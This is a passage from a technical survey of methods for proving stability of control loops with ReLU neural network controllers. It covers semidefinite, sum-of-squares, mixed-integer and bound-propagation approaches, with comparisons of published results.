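A quadratic expression in v and w with matrix M thus becomes a quadratic expression in a, with the smaller matrix

M_D = [D; ½(I + D)]ᵀ M [D; ½(I + D)]

By the theorem, M gives a valid constraint if and only if M_D is copositive for all 2ⁿ patterns. For a single ReLU, the two conditions are m₁₁ ≥ 0 when it is off and m₁₁ + 2m₁₂ + m₂₂ ≥ 0 when it is on. The ReLU and its mirror image min(0, v) are the only functions that satisfy all the constraints in the set. The mirror image satisfies them because quadratic terms do not change when all signs flip.

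The number of matrices limits the method to very small networks. Four ReLUs need 16 matrices and ten need 1,024, so a typical small controller with 64 ReLUs is far too large. A subset that needs less computation combines the complementarity equations with a single copositive Q of 2n rows. Adding slope constraints between neurons does not improve this subset, because each one is the sum of wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) and wⱼ(wᵢ − vᵢ), which the subset already includes.

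Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared the subset with the complete set on a loop with four states and four ReLUs, scaling the ReLUs' influence on the loop by a gain α. They proved stability up to α = 0.699 with the subset and up to 1.10 with the complete set. Computing 20 performance bounds took 17.5 seconds with the subset and 22.1 seconds with the complete set.

Apart from borderline cases, the subset lacks no valid constraints, although Vahedi Noori and colleagues take this difference as a sign that some are missing. If a quadratic expression is strictly positive for every nonzero input to the ReLUs, adding a large enough multiple of the sum of all wᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ) makes its matrix copositive, and the complementarity equations allow that addition. The loss comes from replacing copositive matrices with sums S + N. This replacement is exact for the four-row matrices in the complete set but conservative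 for the eight-row matrix in the subset.

The same construction improves Lipschitz bounds. A Lipschitz constant involves pairs of inputs, each with its own activation pattern, so the complete set has 4ⁿ matrices. For a network with three ReLUs, LipSDP's constraints gave a bound of 1.2528 in 0.3 seconds, and the complete set gave 1.1817 in 3.6 seconds. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is tight. The norm product of the published weights is 2.53, so LipSDP already removed most of the looseness.

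### Comparing V over several steps

A quadratic V can make the analysis conservative even when the ReLU model is exact. For example, the plant x⁺ = −0.25x + u with the controller u = −1.75 ReLU(x) moves a positive state x to −2x and a negative one to −0.25x, so the distance from the origin halves every two steps. But V = x² quadruples after every positive state, and with one state variable every quadratic V is a multiple of x². No quadratic V can therefore prove stability by decreasing at every step, however accurately the constraints describe the ReLU.

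One remedy is to require V to fall over several steps instead of one. In this loop, V = x² falls by three quarters every two steps. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines this multi-step condition with the products above. It treats one ReLU at N successive steps as N separate ReLUs, so the products also link different time steps.

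The method was tested on a two-state system in feedback with one ReLU, again with an adjustable gain α, and compared with constraints that hold for every function with slopes between 0 and 1.

| Number of steps | Largest α, slope constraints | Largest α, ReLU constraints | Time, slope | Time, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 3.8 s | 4.7 s |
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.30 | 4.0 s | 5.2 s |
| 8 | 0.88 | 33.5 | 4.1 s | 5.1 s |
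| 12 | 0.89 | 181.5 | 4.3 s | 5.3 s |

With one step there is only one ReLU, so no products between neurons arise and the two tests agree. No test based on slopes alone can certify a gain above 1.087, because the function w = v, which the ReLU constraints exclude, also has an allowed slope and makes the loop unstable at that gain.

Even 181.5 is conservative, because the loop is stable for every α. After the first steps, its output follows

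y(k + 1) = 0.5y(k) + 2w(k) + 0.92w(k − 1), with w = ReLU(−αy)

Once y is nonnegative, the ReLU stays off, and y halves at every step starting with the step after next. A negative y either shrinks toward zero or becomes nonnegative at the next step.

This example is unusually favorable. On a system with four states and two ReLUs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues bounded how strongly the loop can amplify a disturbance. With one step, the ReLU constraints lowered the bound from 34.4 to 7.6, but with six steps they lowered it only from 4.3 to 3.1. The six-step programs took 0.6 seconds with slope constraints and 1.3 seconds with ReLU constraints.

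### Proving that a bound is exact or a loop unstable

An upper bound from a solver normally comes with no indication of how loose it is. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presents a check that can prove afterwards that a bound is exact. The paper's program bounds how far the output of a network with one hidden layer can move when the input stays within a distance ε of a given point. The paper calls this quantity a local Lipschitz constant, although it is a distance and not a ratio. Adding the constant 1 to the list of v and w lets the program use the inequalities w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v directly and take the biases into account.

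The semidefinite program has a dual, a second program whose solution can show whether the bound is exact. This solution is a matrix H whose entries represent the products of all pairs of entries from the list (1, input, neuron outputs). If H has rank one, it equals hhᵀ for some vector h, which contains an input at which the network reaches the bound, so the bound is exact. If H has a higher rank, the bound may or may not be exact.

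For a network with three inputs and six ReLUs, the program took 0.053 seconds, and H had rank one. For a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, the full program was too large, but with ε = 0.1 only 26 ReLUs could switch, so the others could be replaced by exact linear terms. The reduced program took 2,289 seconds and again gave an exact bound. Its H has 811 rows, 784 of them for pixels, whereas a controller with two state variables and 26 ReLUs that could switch would need only 29. Around the target of a control loop, the method of Ebihara and colleagues gives the largest deviation of the control input but not its direction, so, like a Lipschitz constant, it cannot certify an unstable plant on its own.

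A dual program can also show that a loop is unstable. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, study bias-free ReLU loops in continuous time. If their stability test has no solution, its dual has one. A dual solution of rank one contains a starting state h₁ whose trajectory is

x(t) = e^(λt) h₁, with λ ≥ 0

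This trajectory never reaches the target, so the engineer knows that the loop itself is at fault and not the proof.

If the rank is higher, Nishinaka and colleagues move up a hierarchy of larger linear matrix inequalities. With n state variables and m ReLUs, the matrix at level N has N(n + m) rows. In an example with two state variables and five ReLUs, the first two levels were inconclusive, and the third, with 21 rows, proved instability with λ = 0.49. Nishinaka and colleagues leave open whether the hierarchy always finds such a trajectory if one exists. Even if it does, it will not detect instability in loops whose trajectories only spiral outward, because a rank-one solution always describes motion along a straight line from the target.

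### From global stability to a region of attraction

The stability tests described so far are global, so they can succeed only if the loop is stable for every starting state. This is no restriction for a linear plant with a bias-free ReLU controller, but a bounded region of attraction requires biases or a nonlinear plant. For example, an actuator that saturates at ±1 can be written with two biased ReLUs:

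sat(x) = x − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

The loop x⁺ = 1.1x − sat(x) converges exactly from the states between −10 and 10.

Control engineers also call the ReLU a ramp function and use such formulas to describe piecewise affine systems. Ebihara and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on these systems by Groff, Valmorbida and Gomes da Silva that describes the ReLU similarly. Model predictive control of a linear plant with constraints often gives a piecewise affine control law, which is why *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) treats ReLU networks as a natural way to approximate it.

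Biases add constant and linear terms to the stability condition, and a proof for a bounded region needs another term so that the condition only has to hold inside the region. Sum-of-squares programming can handle all of these terms, as well as polynomial plants. A polynomial that equals a sum of squared polynomials is never negative, and a semidefinite program can search for such a sum. The multipliers can be polynomials instead of numbers.

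Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, apply this in continuous time. They describe the region by d(x) ≥ 0, the ReLUs by inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 and equations hⱼ = 0, and look for a polynomial V such that

−V̇ − p d − Σ sᵢgᵢ − Σ tⱼhⱼ is a sum of squares

Here V̇ is the rate of change of V, the multipliers p and sᵢ are also sums of squares, and the tⱼ are arbitrary polynomials. When the state is in the region and the neuron outputs are the true ones, the subtracted terms sum to at least zero, so V cannot increase. A small extra term can enforce a strict decrease.

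The procedure starts with a region and uses interval arithmetic to bound every neuron over it. If the solver finds no Lyapunov function V, the procedure shrinks the region and tries again. Once the solver finds a V, a second optimization problem is solved to search for the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the region.

Newton and Papachristodoulou's first example is a Duffing oscillator, a damped spring whose force includes a cubic term, with a controller of two layers of two ReLUs each. They proved convergence from every state using a V of degree four. When they linearized the oscillator and put a sector bound on the cubic term, they could certify only a circle of radius 0.2. Because this comparison changed the model of the plant, it shows the value of treating the plant exactly but gives little evidence about the benefit of modeling the ReLUs exactly. The oscillator is also globally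 stable without a controller.

In discrete time, the same program became too large to solve because the polynomials have a higher degree. With two state variables and four neurons, V̇ has degree six in continuous time, and the semidefinite matrix has up to 84 rows. In discrete time, substituting the cubic plant into V raises the degree to twelve and the number of rows to as many as 924.

The discrete-time framework in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) avoids these high degrees by making the next state a separate variable. V can also depend on the neuron outputs, so it can have a different formula for each activation pattern. This solves the earlier problem with the plant x⁺ = −0.25x + u. There, V = x² + 8 ReLU(x)² equals 9x² for positive states and x² for negative ones. In one step, V falls from 9x² to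 4x² if the state is positive and from x² to 0.56x² if it is negative, which proves stability.

This freedom needs an additional check when the proof covers only a bounded region. Detailleur and colleagues give the example x⁺ = 2x on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, with

V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5

The loop is unstable, yet V decreases at every state in the interval except 0, because it peaks at the target and slopes down on both sides. A solver can therefore return this V as a valid solution. A second program detects the error by searching for a sublevel set inside the interval. None exists, because V is lowest at −2 and 2. Detailleur and colleagues also propose new programs for regions of attraction that need less prior knowledge of the system, and polynomial descriptions of tanh-like activation functions.

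Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* and judge that the certified regions are generally conservative. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding stability is NP-hard even for a network with a single neuron, so some of this conservatism is unavoidable.

The size of the programs is the more immediate obstacle. The discrete-time framework describes the network twice, once for the current state and once for the next, so a pendulum controller with 64 ReLUs leads to 134 variables. If all polynomials have degree two, the main matrix has at most 135 rows, which is manageable. At degree four it can have 9,180 rows, several times more than in the largest semidefinite programs that Sulehman and Mu solved.

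## Exact ReLU models with binary variables, and their cost

A semidefinite program can describe every ReLU exactly and still fail to certify a stable loop, because it replaces the set of copositive matrices with one that is easier to handle. A mixed-integer program avoids this replacement by using a binary (0 or 1) variable for each ReLU, which makes the problem nonconvex. The result is exact apart from rounding error, so the solver either shows that V decreases everywhere in a set or finds a state where it does not.

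### One ReLU, one binary variable

Let v be the input of a ReLU, w its output, and l ≤ v ≤ h its pre-activation bounds, with l negative and h positive. The encoding is

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ v − l(1 − t), w ≤ ht, with t = 0 or 1

If t = 1, the third inequality becomes w ≤ v. Together with w ≥ v, this gives w = v, and w ≥ 0 then requires v ≥ 0. If t = 0, the fourth inequality forces w to zero, and w ≥ v then requires v ≤ 0. The variable t is therefore the neuron's entry in the activation pattern, and it replaces the complementarity condition w(w − v) = 0. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) shows that this method can encode whole ReLU networks on bounded sets, as well as controllers that solve a quadratic program at every step.

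The constants l and h come from the weight matrices, for example through interval arithmetic. Any valid pair gives an exact model, even a loose one, but a pair that is too narrow invalidates the proof. The neuron input 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 from the first example lies in [−2, 4] when both states are within 1 of zero. If h is set to 3, no w satisfies the inequalities at v = 3.5. The model then excludes states with that input, so the solver can report a proof even if V increases at one of them.

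Choosing a huge constant without calculation is not safe either. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* for the case where V is itself a ReLU network. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by any positive factor gives another Lyapunov function, so the values of V's neurons can exceed any number fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues calculate their constant using interval arithmetic.

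A neuron that cannot switch needs no binary variable, because a single linear equation replaces all four inequalities.

### The decrease check as one program

Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, combine these encodings into a single check. For a linear plant, a quadratic V = xᵀPx and a set X with flat faces, the program is

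maximize (x⁺)ᵀPx⁺ − xᵀPx

subject to the following conditions:

- The state x lies in X, and at least one of its entries has absolute value ε or more.
- Every ReLU in every layer satisfies its four inequalities, with v computed from the weights and biases.
- The last layer gives u, and x⁺ = Ax + Bu.

If the maximum is negative, V decreases at every state in X outside a small box around the target. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample, a state where V does not decrease. For a piecewise affine plant, Chen and colleagues add one binary variable per piece.

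The program must leave out the small box because the objective is zero at the target, and including that point would prevent the maximum from being negative. The proof must then cover the box separately, which is easy. Chen and colleagues make the box small enough that the loop is linear inside it, then check the eigenvalues of that linear loop. If V is quadratic, a decrease on the edge of the box also implies a decrease inside, because the loop is linear there and halving x divides the change in V by four without changing its sign.

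The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every t take any value between 0 and 1, which can only raise the maximum. If this relaxed maximum is negative, the proof is complete. If not, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with a chosen t set to 0 and the other with it set to 1, and repeats the process on each. It discards a branch once its relaxed maximum is negative.

Even with every t fixed, the objective is a difference of two convex functions and is not concave, so a local search can miss the true maximum. The solver therefore has to split the ranges of continuous variables too. Chen et al. and Schwan et al. both use Gurobi, a commercial solver, for this.

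### Loose bounds and slow solvers

The constants l and h affect the solver's speed through the relaxation. When t can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the last two inequalities leaves

w ≤ h(v − l)/(h − l)

The relaxed neuron's input and output can therefore be any point in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the line from (l, 0) to (h, h). At v = 0, where the true output is zero, the relaxed output can reach −hl/(h − l), which is 1.33 for bounds of [−2, 4] and 13.3 for [−20, 40]. With looser bounds, the solver has to fix more variables before a branch's relaxed maximum becomes negative.

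An engineer can spend time computing tighter bounds on each neuron's input before solving the main program. One method minimizes and maximizes the input over the relaxed model of the earlier layers, which takes two linear programs per neuron. Suppose two first-layer neurons both compute ReLU(x) for |x| ≤ 1, and a second-layer neuron receives their difference plus 0.5. Its true input is always 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1.5], which contains both signs, so the neuron would need a binary variable. The linear programs give [0, 1], which proves that the neuron is always on and needs no binary variable. Keeping the earlier layers' binary variables gives the exact range, but requires two mixed-integer programs per neuron.

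*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) measured the effect on controllers for a plant with four states and two control inputs. Sosnin and Tsay trained 100 networks with six layers of ten ReLUs and 100 with a single layer of 60. One task was to find how far the state can get in a given direction within four steps, which requires four copies of the controller. The table gives averages for the six-layer networks, with a limit of one hour per solver run. The relaxation gap is the difference between the relaxed and true maxima.

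| Source of the bounds | Time for the bounds | Relaxation gap | Solver time | Solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 s | 2.2 million % | 996 s | 76 |
| Linear programs, one layer at a time | 1.7 s | 67,000% | 809 s | 76 |
| Linear programs, all earlier layers | 9.4 s | 5,000% | 423 s | 86 |
| Same, with a stronger encoding | 85 s | 3,100% | 272 s | 96 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 1,126 s | 40% | 5.7 s | 100 |

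The solver times cover only the problems that every method solved, so they leave out the hardest cases. For a single question, the linear programs with the stronger encoding had the lowest total time, at 357 seconds. The exact bounds took the longest to compute but left almost no work for the solver. They are worth computing when an engineer has many questions about the same network and set of states. A search for V is one such case, because the bounds do not depend on V.

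Tighter bounds helped less in the second task, finding the largest difference between a network and the controller it imitates. For the six-layer networks, exact bounds lowered the average solver time from 1,238 to 885 seconds. Sosnin and Tsay suggest that most of the difficulty comes from the encoding of the imitated controller, which bounds on the network do not simplify.

Which network shape is easier to verify also depends on the task. With interval bounds, the solver finished the four-step task for all 100 single-layer networks but only 76 of the deep ones. In the comparison with the imitated controller, it finished 19 single-layer networks and 67 deep ones. Both shapes have 60 ReLUs, so the number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of solver time.

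### Searching for V with counterexamples

The check needs a matrix P. Chen and colleagues find one by alternating between a learner, which proposes P, and a verifier, which runs the mixed-integer program. For a fixed state x, the change V(x⁺) − V(x) is linear in the entries of P, so each counterexample the verifier finds gives the learner one linear inequality that a valid P must satisfy.

The learner considers all matrices P with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 that satisfy the inequalities collected so far, and picks the one that minimizes

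−Σ log(V(xⱼ) − V(xⱼ⁺)) − log det P − log det(I − P)

where the sum runs over the counterexamples xⱼ. Each term grows without limit near one of the edges of the allowed set, so the minimum, called the analytic center, lies well inside. With no counterexamples yet, it is P = ½I. The next counterexample rules out the proposed P and, because P was central, a sizable part of the remaining candidates as well.

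If the set of valid matrices contains a ball of radius r, the search ends within O(n³/r²) rounds, where n is the number of states. If the inequalities contradict each other, this proves that no quadratic V exists for the set X, but there is no limit on how many rounds it can take to reach a contradiction.

For the earlier loop x⁺ = −0.25x − 1.75 ReLU(x), the first counterexample is enough to prove that no quadratic V exists. For such cases, Chen and colleagues build V from the current and the next state:

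V(x) = [x; x⁺]ᵀ P [x; x⁺]

This V can have a different quadratic formula on each affine piece of the loop, although P has only 2n rows. In the example, P = I is enough. In one step, V = x² + (x⁺)² falls from 5x² to 4.25x² if x is positive, and from 1.06x² to 0.31x² if x is negative. Verification now has to cover two steps of the loop, which doubles the number of binary variables.

Chen and colleagues tested both forms of V on networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC). The plants were an unstable linear system and a pendulum next to an elastic wall, with the pendulum linearized separately for contact and no contact.

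| Plant | Network | V built from | Scale of X | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two states | 3 layers of 10 | Current state | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
| Linear, two states | 3 layers of 10 | Current and next state | 1.0 | 5 | 51 s |
| Pendulum and wall | 2 layers of 20 | Current state | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum and wall | 2 layers of 20 | Current and next state | 1.0 | 9 | 124 s |

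The scale is measured relative to a reference set taken from the MPC controller, and is the largest for which the search succeeded. For the linear plant, the reference set is that controller's region of attraction. In two dimensions, a scale of 0.89 corresponds to 79 per cent of the reference set's area. These figures describe the set on which V decreases, and the certified region is the largest sublevel set of V inside it. Chen and colleagues plot the certified regions but do not give their areas.

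For the linear plant, they also removed the loss from fitting a sublevel set into X by adding a final step that replaces the network's output with the nearest control input that keeps the next state in the reference set. This makes the set invariant by construction, so a valid V certifies all of it. The search took five rounds and 64 seconds. The added step solves a small quadratic program, which the verifier can also encode with binary variables. For the piecewise affine pendulum, that step would be a mixed-integer program, for which no such encoding is available.

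These proofs can require tight solver tolerances. In the last round for the linear plant with a quadratic V, the maximum was −0.0000007, at a state on the edge of the excluded box. V is only 0.000056 there, so this is a decrease of 1.3 per cent, but a solver with coarse tolerances could not distinguish it from zero. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020), Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues set the tolerances to 10⁻⁹ and accept a proof only if the maximum is below −10⁻⁸. They also stop the solver as soon as it finds a clear counterexample, even if a worse one exists.

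### Nonlinear plants and larger regions

Wu and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear plants and train the controller together with V, both as ReLU networks. They divide the state space into boxes and enclose the plant between two linear functions on each. The verifier then solves a mixed-integer program with linear constraints. When it returns a state at which V does decrease under the true plant, they further divide the box containing that state.

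They also try to make the certified region as large as possible. After proving that V decreases on a box, they solve another mixed-integer program to find the minimum of V in the frame around the box. This minimum limits the level of the certified sublevel set, as in the method of Ledesma Martin and Pauli. The table gives the average results.

| Plant | States | Box | Certified area or volume | Share of the box | Time |
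|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | ±12 | 61 | 11% | 8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | ±3 | 8 | 22% | 10 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | ±1 | 0.021 | 0.13% | up to 1.6 hours |
| Planar drone | 6 | ±1 | 0.011 | 0.017% | 13 hours |

The best average area among the competing methods was 14 for the pendulum and 1.8 for path tracking, and none of those methods certified the cart or the drone. Even so, the certified share of the box drops sharply as the number of states increases. This is partly because the largest ball inside a cube fills 31 per cent of it in four dimensions and only 8 per cent in six. The rest of the drop occurs because the sublevel sets fit the box much less well than a ball does.

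The times for the pendulum and path tracking are short because the mixed-integer solver is rarely called. Wu and colleagues find most counterexamples with a gradient search and use the solver for the final check. The gradient search is fast, but when it finds no counterexample, one may still exist. When the solver had to find every counterexample, the pendulum took more than 300 seconds instead of 8, and the success rate in path tracking fell from 100 to 10 per cent. In all four cases, the guarantee is convergence to a small neighborhood of the target.

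### Listing the activation regions

An engineer can also list the activation patterns that occur instead of searching over them. Each pattern holds on a polyhedral region where the loop is affine, x⁺ = Aᵢx + cᵢ. After finding which regions can lead to which others, the engineer solves a semidefinite program to look for a separate quadratic function Vᵢ on each region such that Vⱼ(x⁺) < Vᵢ(x) for every possible transition from region i to region j. The method is flexible because these functions do not have to agree at the borders.

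Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on MPC controllers, which are piecewise affine like ReLU networks. The first controller had two states and 211 regions. The approach that lists the regions took 39 seconds, with 0.25 seconds spent on the semidefinite program and most of the rest on the transitions. The mixed-integer search first proved that no suitable V exists if V depends only on the current state, or only on the current and next states. It found a suitable V when V also depended on the state after that. This took 4,380 seconds with one binary variable per region, and 369 seconds with an encoding that used 64 variables instead of 211.

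The result was reversed on a second controller, with four states and 193 regions. Computing the transitions took 30 seconds, but the semidefinite program was numerically ill-posed and the solver found no solution. The mixed-integer search found a valid V in 681 seconds. Two examples are too few to tell which approach is better, but they show that a few hundred regions are manageable for both.

For a system with two states, a network with two layers of 32 ReLUs has at most 279,841 regions, far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ on/off combinations of its 64 ReLUs. Each ReLU in the first layer switches along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two states, and 32 lines divide the plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions. Within each of these regions, the inputs to the second layer are affine, so another 32 ReLUs divide it into at most 529 pieces, which gives the total of 529² = 279,841. With six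 states, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.3 trillion. An actual network can have far fewer regions than these limits.

### Certificates from the approximation error

When a network imitates an MPC controller that is known to be stable, a proof can treat the network as that controller plus an error e(x), the difference between the network's output and the MPC output. The idea is the same as splitting the controller into a stabilizing linear part and a remainder, but the MPC controller is a better baseline. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* uses mixed-integer linear programs to compute exactly the largest error on the whole domain and the Lipschitz constant of e near the target. This is possible because the optimality conditions of the MPC problem also have an on-off form, in which either a constraint is active or its multiplier is zero.

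If the largest error is below a first threshold, every trajectory from a certified set ends up near the target. For the state to reach the target itself, the error has to shrink along with the state. The second condition ensures this by limiting the Lipschitz constant of e on the set where the MPC controller is linear. The error must also be small enough that the state enters that set.

Schwan and colleagues compared this Lipschitz test with a direct check of a Lyapunov function. They used a double integrator, x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂ and x₂⁺ = x₂ + u, with the control input limited to ±1 and both states to ±10. They sampled an MPC controller at 1,000 states and trained ReLU networks with different numbers of layers and neurons to imitate it. The Lyapunov function was J*(x), the cost of MPC's optimal plan from state x. Evaluating J* at the next state requires solving an optimization problem inside the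 program, so they encoded that problem's optimality conditions with additional binary variables.

| What the Lipschitz test proves | Largest error must be below | Lipschitz constant of the error must be below |
|---|---|---|
| The state ends up near the target | 0.1673 | no condition |
| The state converges to the target | 0.0010 | 0.0436 |

As the networks grew, their largest error fell below 0.1673, so the test could show that the state ends up near the target. But no network reached 0.0010. The Lipschitz constant of the error was generally orders of magnitude above its limit, so the Lipschitz test never proved convergence to the target. Schwan and colleagues note that this constant can increase when a network has more neurons than it needs. A network can stay close to the MPC controller everywhere and still have a very different slope between the training samples.

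The direct check proved convergence for nearly all the networks, including small ones for which the Lipschitz test proved nothing. It failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which Schwan and colleagues attribute to chance in training. The Lipschitz test proves less because it has to allow for the worst possible error of a given size, whatever its direction. Loose weight-matrix bounds cannot explain the difference, because the largest error was computed exactly and still did not meet the stricter limit.

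Schwan and colleagues measured solver times in a separate experiment, with networks that imitate an MPC controller for a power converter. The times grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer, and also increased with longer MPC plans. Computing the largest error was faster than checking J* for small networks but slower for larger ones, even though the J* check has a nonconvex objective. A simplified version of the check was faster still. It tests only whether MPC could continue from the network's first input without adding too much to the cost of the best plan. For comparison, they cite a statistical method that needed about 500 hours on a problem of similar size to the double integrator and gave only 99 per cent confidence.

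They add that the number of binary variables does not depend on the number of states, so the method need not suffer from the curse of dimensionality. They are right about the binary variables, but a quadratic objective also forces the solver to split the ranges of continuous variables, and more states can mean more ranges to split.

The error certificate works much better if the baseline is designed to tolerate errors. For the converter, Schwan and colleagues designed an MPC controller that withstands any disturbance of up to 0.1 in its control input. A network with two layers of 50 ReLUs deviated from this controller by at most 0.073, so the network brings the state close to the target from every starting state for which the MPC problem has a solution. A linear controller then takes over. This proof needs no Lipschitz constant and no nonconvex objective.

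For an ordinary MPC controller on the same converter, the largest error was 0.24. The direct check still proved stability, but left open how large the certified region is. To find a region that is certain to lie inside it, Schwan and colleagues first describe the states and inputs from which MPC can continue by inequalities Dx + Eu ≤ d. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L and is zero at the target, all of these inequalities hold on a ball of radius

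min dᵢ/(‖Dᵢ‖ + ‖Eᵢ‖L)

where Dᵢ and Eᵢ are the rows of D and E. The largest suitable sublevel set of J* inside this ball is certified. Schwan and colleagues call the resulting region very conservative and blame the Lipschitz bound. A loose bound on L can therefore shrink the certified region even when the proof of decrease is exact.

### What makes the problem hard

Virmaux and Scaman, who developed SeqLip, proved in 2018 that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. The difficulty already appears when the output is the sum of the ReLUs. The network's gradient at a state is then the sum of the weight rows of all ReLUs that are on. If there are as many inputs as neurons and the rows are linearly independent, every on-off combination occurs, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any subset of the rows can form.

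For any graph, one can assign a row to each node so that the squared length of the sum of any subset's rows equals the number of edges between that subset and the other nodes, plus a negligible amount. The Lipschitz constant then determines the largest number of edges that any division of the graph into two groups can cut. Finding this number is a classic NP-hard problem. Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that even approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is hard.

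In this argument the number of inputs grows along with the number of neurons, whereas a controller often has only a few inputs. With one hidden layer of n ReLUs and d states, the number of regions is at most

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the n neurons. For a fixed d, this grows only as nᵈ, and a computer can examine each region quickly. For 64 neurons, the limit is 2,081 regions with two states, 679,121 with four and about 4 trillion with twelve.

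A 2025 result shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid an exponent that, like d, grows with the number of inputs, even for one hidden layer. Listing the regions is therefore close to the best general method.

Depth is a separate source of computational hardness. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it 20 times gives 524,288 peaks with only 40 ReLUs. A deep network can use such layers to extract the binary digits of a single input and test whether they satisfy a logical formula. A 2026 result confirms that finding the exact Lipschitz constant of deep networks remains NP-hard even when they have only one input.

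| Hidden layers | Inputs | What grows | Exact Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Not limited | Neurons and inputs | NP-hard |
| One | Fixed number d | Neurons | Polynomial time, with an exponent that depends on d |
| Fixed number, at least two | Fixed number d | Neurons | Polynomial time, with a larger exponent |
| Not limited | One | Layers | NP-hard |

These results describe how the worst case grows. A solver can be much faster on a particular network, but the results still indicate where exact methods might be practical. A pendulum controller with two layers of 32 ReLUs has at most 279,841 regions, which a computer can handle. For the quadcopter network of Gu and Kumar, with 12 states and five layers of 64 ReLUs, the same calculation gives a limit of about 10⁶³ regions.

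## Bound propagation combined with case splitting

Bound propagation with case splitting lies between interval arithmetic, which bounds a network almost instantly but loosely, and mixed-integer solving, which is exact but may not finish. The verifier first computes a quick bound on the condition it has to prove. Where that bound is too weak, the verifier divides the problem into cases and bounds each one again.

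### Two lines around each ReLU

Take an undecided ReLU with output w, whose input v lies between l and h. Its graph lies below the line from (l, 0) to (h, h) and above every line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αv ≤ w ≤ h(v − l)/(h − l)

On the interval [−1, 2], the upper line is ⅔(v + 1), and the lower line can be 0, v or any line between them. A mixed-integer solver uses the same upper line when it relaxes the binary variable. With only one line on each side, the verifier can compute bounds by substitution, without a solver.

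Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on F = cᵀw + d, where w lists the outputs of the last hidden layer. It replaces each output by its lower line if the coefficient in c is positive, and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is linear in the inputs of those neurons. These inputs equal Wz + b, where z lists the outputs of the layer before, so multiplying the coefficients by W gives a linear function of z. The same two steps carry the bound back through every layer to the state:

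F(x) ≥ aᵀx + b₀ for every x in the box

The right-hand side reaches its minimum at a corner of the box, and the signs of a determine which corner. This procedure is called CROWN. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues compares the compute it needs to that of one gradient computation during training. The lines require pre-activation bounds, which the verifier can find by running the same procedure with each neuron as the output.

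As an example, take

F(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.2, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 2

The true minimum is 0.2. The first ReLU's input lies in [−1, 2] and the second's in [−2, 1]. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest first output, 0, with the largest second output, 1, and gives F ≥ −0.8. For the linear bound, the first ReLU has a positive coefficient and is at least αx. The second has a negative one and is at most ⅓(x + 1). Hence

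F(x) ≥ αx − ⅓(x + 1) + 0.2

With α = 0 or α = 1, the minimum is again −0.8. With α = ⅓, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.13, which is still negative, so the proof fails. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN can optimize this choice of slopes, which the "alpha" in its name refers to.

### Why splitting works and what it costs

The next step is to split the interval at its midpoint, 0.5. On the left half, the second ReLU is always off and the first is never negative, so F ≥ 0.2. On the right half, the first ReLU is always on and the second is at most ⅔(x − 0.5), so F ≥ ⅓x + 0.53, which is at least 0.7. The property therefore holds on both halves, which completes the proof.

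Splitting works because the lines move closer to the graph as the interval shrinks. The upper line exceeds the ReLU by at most a quarter of the interval's width, and the gap disappears once the interval lies entirely on one side of zero. For smooth functions such as tanh and sine, halving the interval reduces the gap about fourfold. If F exceeds zero by some fixed margin throughout the box, all pieces below a certain size will pass.

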